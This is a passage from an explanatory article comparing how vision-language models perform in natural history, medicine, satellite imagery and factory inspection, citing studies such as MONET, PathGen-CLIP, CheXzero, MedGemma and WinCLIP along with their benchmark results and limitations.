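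Fine-tuning GroundingDINO on ten labelled examples of each category helped it far more than written instructions helped the generative models, and more than tripled its industrial score. The category names alone were evidently not enough to establish what it should look for, although it may also have learned new visual features during fine-tuning. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the best team reached 50.1 with ten examples per category, compared with 33.3 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO. Small detectors trained on all the available labels averaged about 55 on the full benchmark.

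The effect of instructions is harder to judge. They helped Qwen a little and seemed to halve Gemini's score. But Robicheaux and colleagues give two scores for Gemini with category names alone, 13.3 in their main results and 5.6 in a comparison with other benchmarks. If the lower figure is right, instructions made almost no difference. The instructions may also have been weak, because GPT-4o wrote the first drafts, which people then corrected, and it often relied on the category names instead of the example images.

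This measure also puts generative models at a disadvantage because they don't report a confidence for each box. Gemini's low scores therefore don't show that it couldn't recognise the objects. Google has also released much stronger models since.

In medicine, a single model can already handle several kinds of image. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a family of generative models, and MedSigLIP, the image encoder they use. MedSigLIP's training data included chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and tissue slides. It works across these fields because it was trained on all of them, so we can't infer much from its success about whether a model can work in a field it wasn't trained on.

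### Learning medical concepts from the literature

For dermatology, MONET's developers took OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further with the same method on 105,550 skin images, paired with text from medical textbooks and articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. Unlike species labels, figure captions in medical articles often describe the particular image, so MONET could learn what doctors mean by words such as "ulcer" and "dome-shaped" without anyone labelling those features by hand.

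Like CLIP, MONET scores a concept by comparing the image with a phrase that names it. The developers tested this on 21 concepts that experts had labelled in 1,645 images. They measured AUROC, here the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. MONET averaged 0.766 and the original CLIP 0.692. An image classifier trained on expert concept labels also averaged 0.692, but it had few labels to learn from. *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), from the Allen School, the computer science school where some of the developers work, describes MONET as "comparable" to such classifiers.

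MONET's gain over CLIP is a reason to try the same method in other fields, using each field's own data. The gain doesn't show that MONET always detects the named feature, because a model that recognises a disease could predict the features that usually accompany it without detecting them.

MONET's scores are imperfect but useful for auditing. The team used it to score concepts in more than 70,000 magnified skin images from ISIC, a collection that many developers use for training, and compared the malignant images with the benign ones. Ulcers were more common in the malignant images, as a doctor would expect, but orange stickers were more common in the benign ones. According to the Allen School, this is because doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tended to be benign. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign.

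The team also compared images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. Redness was associated with benign lesions in Vienna and with malignant ones in Barcelona. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on one hospital's images and tested them on the other's.

| Trained in | AUROC at the same hospital | AUROC at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.885 | 0.707 |
| Barcelona | 0.844 | 0.741 |

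To find out what was causing the errors, the program grouped similar test images and looked for groups with low accuracy. It compared each of these with a similar group that the classifier labeled accurately, and listed the concepts that differed. One of the Vienna classifier's weak groups stood out for concepts related to redness. The classifier had called 55 of the 74 malignant lesions in that group benign, possibly because it had learned that red lesions are usually harmless.

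This comparison can't prove that redness caused the mistakes, so the team also tested the method on classifiers deliberately trained to rely on a misleading concept. MONET ranked that concept first for at least one weak group in 59% of 100 trials, compared with 27% for CLIP. Each trial had about 20 weak groups, so the test was fairly lenient, but equally so for both models.

Later projects used much more data. *Derm1M* (2025) introduced a CLIP-style model called DermLIP and a dataset of about a million skin images with text. The paper attributes part of DermLIP's zero-shot accuracy to encoders already trained on medical material, and part to a text encoder that accepts longer descriptions. In *DermFM-Zero*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained an image encoder on 3 million skin images without text, then used contrastive training on about a million image-text pairs.

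Yan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to find components that responded to rulers, pen marks and hair in skin images. When they switched off the five components most active for each, AUROC on images containing these distractions rose by 12% to 38%. Developers may therefore not need to retrain a model to correct some of the problems found in an audit.

### New hospitals and patient groups

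A model trained on a field's own data can still fail at a new hospital. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text. The model compared small images of tissue with two sentences, one for tumour and one for normal tissue. The images came from five hospitals, none of which were in its training data.

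Three of the hospitals used the same scanner, so Guan and Zhou treated them as the baseline. At a fourth hospital, with a different scanner, AUROC was about 0.25 lower. At the fifth, which used yet another scanner, it was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the baseline.

The amount of change in the images didn't predict this. Images from both new hospitals differed greatly from the baseline, and on one measure the fifth hospital's differed twice as much as the fourth's. The model's confidence was more informative. At the fourth hospital, its probabilities bunched around 50%, so it barely separated tumours from normal tissue. Guan and Zhou recommend monitoring confidence as well as changes in the images. But two new hospitals are too few to show that confidence is a reliable guide, and the classifier tested on Japanese wildlife was often highly confident when it mistook other animals for deer.

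Pathology encoders also encode which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that embeddings clustered by hospital more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. The study examined the 50 closest embeddings to each image, and only one of the models had neighbours that were influenced more by cancer type than by hospital.

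A model that reads chest X-rays can have good overall accuracy at a new hospital and still do much worse for some groups of patients. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have a disease, and the model misses it in 10% of the men and 30% of the women. Its overall miss rate is only 14%, although it misses the disease three times as often in women as in men.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of this kind in CheXzero, a contrastive model trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. On 666 images from Stanford, CheXzero matched or outperformed radiologists on three findings, with AUROC between 0.917 and 0.938. But its miss rates varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did, and it tended to miss more disease in women, younger adults and Black patients.

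They also tested CheXzero on 39,053 images from Spain. They considered only findings with more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7, which left 48 of 174. For 31 of these, the miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points. For 45, the miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, meaning the model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, so this gap may come from a handful of young patients, but the other 44 findings also had age gaps of more than 20 points.

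Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, compared MedSigLIP with a MedGemma model that uses it as its image encoder. They tested both on images of light skin from Fitzpatrick17k and on eSkinHealth, which covers neglected tropical skin diseases in West African patients, a group that many datasets leave out. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | West African patients | Light-skinned patients |
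|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, choosing from disease names | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| MedSigLIP, matching images to disease names | 26.5 | 28.4 |
| MedGemma, with 8 labelled examples per disease in the prompt | 18.2 | 20.7 |
| Simple classifier on MedSigLIP's embeddings, 8 examples per disease | 38.8 | 38.4 |

The columns cover different diseases, so comparing them can't show whether skin colour affected accuracy. MedGemma's full training data isn't public, but Wang and colleagues identify only one of their five test collections as part of it, and that collection isn't in the table. The clearest result is that embeddings from the encoder, MedSigLIP, contained disease information that the complete model, MedGemma, failed to use when it wrote an answer.

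### Does the image affect the diagnosis?

When Wang and colleagues added a description of each disease to the list of names, MedGemma's accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k rose from 16.7% to 24.0%. Generic dermatology text of the same length left it at 16.7%, and giving each disease another disease's description lowered it to 12.7%. With CLIP on birds, by contrast, another species' descriptions worked as well as the right ones. MedGemma received the same descriptions with every photograph, so they could hardly have improved its answers unless it compared them with the image. The right descriptions may have helped more here because MedGemma had learned the disease names less well than CLIP had learned the names of birds.

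When the team covered the lesion in 200 images, MedGemma still made a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example, it justified the diagnosis by describing a lesion that was not visible. Asking the model to describe the visible features before deciding reduced the share of these images it diagnosed from 88% to 28%.

Models can answer some medical test questions correctly without seeing the images. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from five pathology benchmarks with and without the images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.0% correctly with the images and 53.5% without them, while random guessing would have scored 32.2%. Medical knowledge and the wording of the options were often enough to find the right answer.

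Training on pathology can raise such scores without making a model rely more on the images. On one set of questions, the pathology model Patho-R1 scored 11.5 points higher than the general model Qwen2.5-VL with images, but 17.3 points higher without them. The images therefore added 5.8 points less to Patho-R1's score than to Qwen2.5-VL's. Averaged over all the benchmarks, this gap was only 1 point. Most of Patho-R1's gain seems to come from better guessing from the text, though the results don't show that pathology training makes a model worse at using images.

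To make a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that several language models could answer without the image. This step and a check for duplicates and faulty questions eliminated more than half of the original 13,139. Pathologists then selected 1,500 of the rest.

### Captions for satellite images

Few people write captions for satellite images, so developers have to make them from other sources. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (2026) describes several methods. RemoteCLIP's developers turned existing labels into sentences, so three boxes around aircraft might become "three aircraft at an airport". SkyScript's developers matched images to tags from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and obtained 2.6 million image-text pairs. Another dataset has 5 million pairs, made by combining web images with automatically generated captions.

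Contrastive training on images and text also works for satellite images. *A Recipe for Improving Remote Sensing VLM Zero Shot Generalization* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write captions for satellite images from the landmarks that Google Maps lists in each area. The researchers then trained a contrastive model on these captioned images and on web images with their existing descriptions. The model set new records on public tests of matching satellite images to text.

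*Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing* (2025) found that captions written from a satellite image alone are often generic and sometimes describe things that aren't there. It proposes adding maps and other records to make captions more detailed, and checking the results for invented content. But a map can list things that the image doesn't show. A caption might mention a primary school when only a roof is visible, or a building that went up after the satellite passed. Species descriptions have the same problem when they mention tail feathers hidden in the photograph.

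Most captions also describe the whole scene. A label such as "residential area" does little to teach a model where each house is or how many there are. General generative models have trouble with numbers too, and questions about quantity were the hardest category for every model tested on *RSVLM-QA* (2025), a set of questions about satellite and aerial images.

Developers have mostly tested satellite models on established collections for classifying scenes and matching images to text. Good results there don't show whether a model will work with a new satellite or on another continent. Testing that would require leaving all images from one satellite or continent out of training. Some of the collections also have overlapping categories, such as "dense residential" and "medium residential". A model may recognize the houses but still choose the wrong label because the boundary between the two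 categories is arbitrary.

### Comparing products with "normal" and "damaged"

A factory may have thousands of photographs of good products and hardly any of a particular defect. *WinCLIP* (2023) showed that the general CLIP model could find defects without training on the product. The program puts the product's name into phrases such as "a photo of a flawless bottle" and "a photo of a damaged bottle". It averages the embeddings of many such phrases into one embedding for normal products and one for damaged products. It then converts the image's similarities to these two embeddings into probabilities, as CLIP does with captions. If the similarity is 0.26 for damaged and 0.24 for normal, the probability of damage is 88% at a temperature of 0.01.

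A small scratch may hardly change the embedding of a whole photograph. WinCLIP therefore also scores many small, overlapping windows and combines the results into a map of likely damage. A second version, WinCLIP+, compares parts of the image with photographs of normal products. A part that doesn't resemble anything in those photographs probably shows a defect.

On MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs, the two versions had the following AUROC scores, in percent.

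| Method | Detecting damaged products | Locating damaged pixels |
|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP, phrases only | 91.8 | 85.1 |
| WinCLIP+, one normal photograph | 93.1 | 95.2 |
| WinCLIP+, four normal photographs | 95.2 | 96.2 |

Words alone were nearly enough to tell whether a product was damaged, but a single photograph of a normal product made the model much better at locating the damage. The location scores overstate how well this would work in practice, because most pixels are undamaged. If 1% of pixels are damaged, and a map marks 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the marked pixels will actually be damaged.

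The phrases also don't specify the type of defect, and "damaged" may not cover every fault. For example, a product with the wrong screw can look flawless to anyone who doesn't know the design.

Generative models could in principle name and locate a defect in one step. The industrial results in Roboflow100-VL, which aren't limited to defects, suggest that the models available in 2025 couldn't yet do this well from text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.7 with category names alone and 6.8 with instructions and example images. In the smaller competition, the best team scored 62.3 on industrial images after learning from ten examples per category. For a new product, collecting a few labelled photographs looked more worthwhile than writing a longer prompt.

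### How the fields differ

The fields differ in how much useful text they have and in how easily a model's users can control or check the images.

| Field | Text about the individual image | Visibility of features | What changes at a new site | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural history | Rare, as most labels only name the species | Good in clear photographs, often poor in camera-trap images | Background, light, camera and species | Usually a wrong record, which someone can correct later |
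| Medicine | Common in journal captions and radiology reports | Usually good if the image is suited to the diagnosis | Scanner, staining, patients and hospital habits | Delayed treatment or an unnecessary procedure |
| Satellite images | Mostly map tags or generated captions | Depends on the ground area each pixel covers | Satellite, season, landscape and buildings | Depends on the use, from a poor search result to a missed disaster |
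| Factory inspection | Mostly general phrases for normal and damaged | Depends on the camera, which the factory can choose | Product, material and lighting | A faulty product shipped or a good one thrown away |

Medicine has an advantage because many of its images already come with text. MONET's developers could use about 100,000 existing image-text pairs, whereas the BioCAP team had to generate captions for 10 million wildlife photographs. But medical text can include information that the image doesn't show, such as a patient's history.

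Better text can't make up for detail missing from the image. A car 4.5 metres long spans 15 pixels if each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, but less than half a pixel if each covers 10 metres. A model may learn that cars are likely in a car park, but it can't count them at the coarser resolution. A factory can often solve this problem by moving the camera closer.

Factories also have more control over distribution shift. They can keep the camera and lighting constant, and take new reference photographs whenever the product changes. A hospital can't choose its patients, and changing its scanner to suit a model would be expensive.

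The cost of errors determines how sure a model should be before someone acts on its answer. Let *p* be the probability that a lesion is malignant, $C_m$ the cost of missing a malignant lesion and $C_f$ the cost of referring a harmless one. Referral has the lower expected cost if

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, doctors should refer any patient whose probability of disease is above 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for a wildlife record, the threshold is 50%.

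This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. At the hospital where PathGen-CLIP failed, most of its probabilities were near 50%, so a 1% threshold would have flagged almost every image, including those of normal tissue.

Human review doesn't remove the risk either. Yan and colleagues asked 30 general practitioners to diagnose simulated cases covering 98 skin conditions. With DermFM-Zero's suggestions, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 48.2% of cases, up from 26.6% without them. But 34.1% of their decisions about treatment or referral were still potentially harmful, down from 40.0%.
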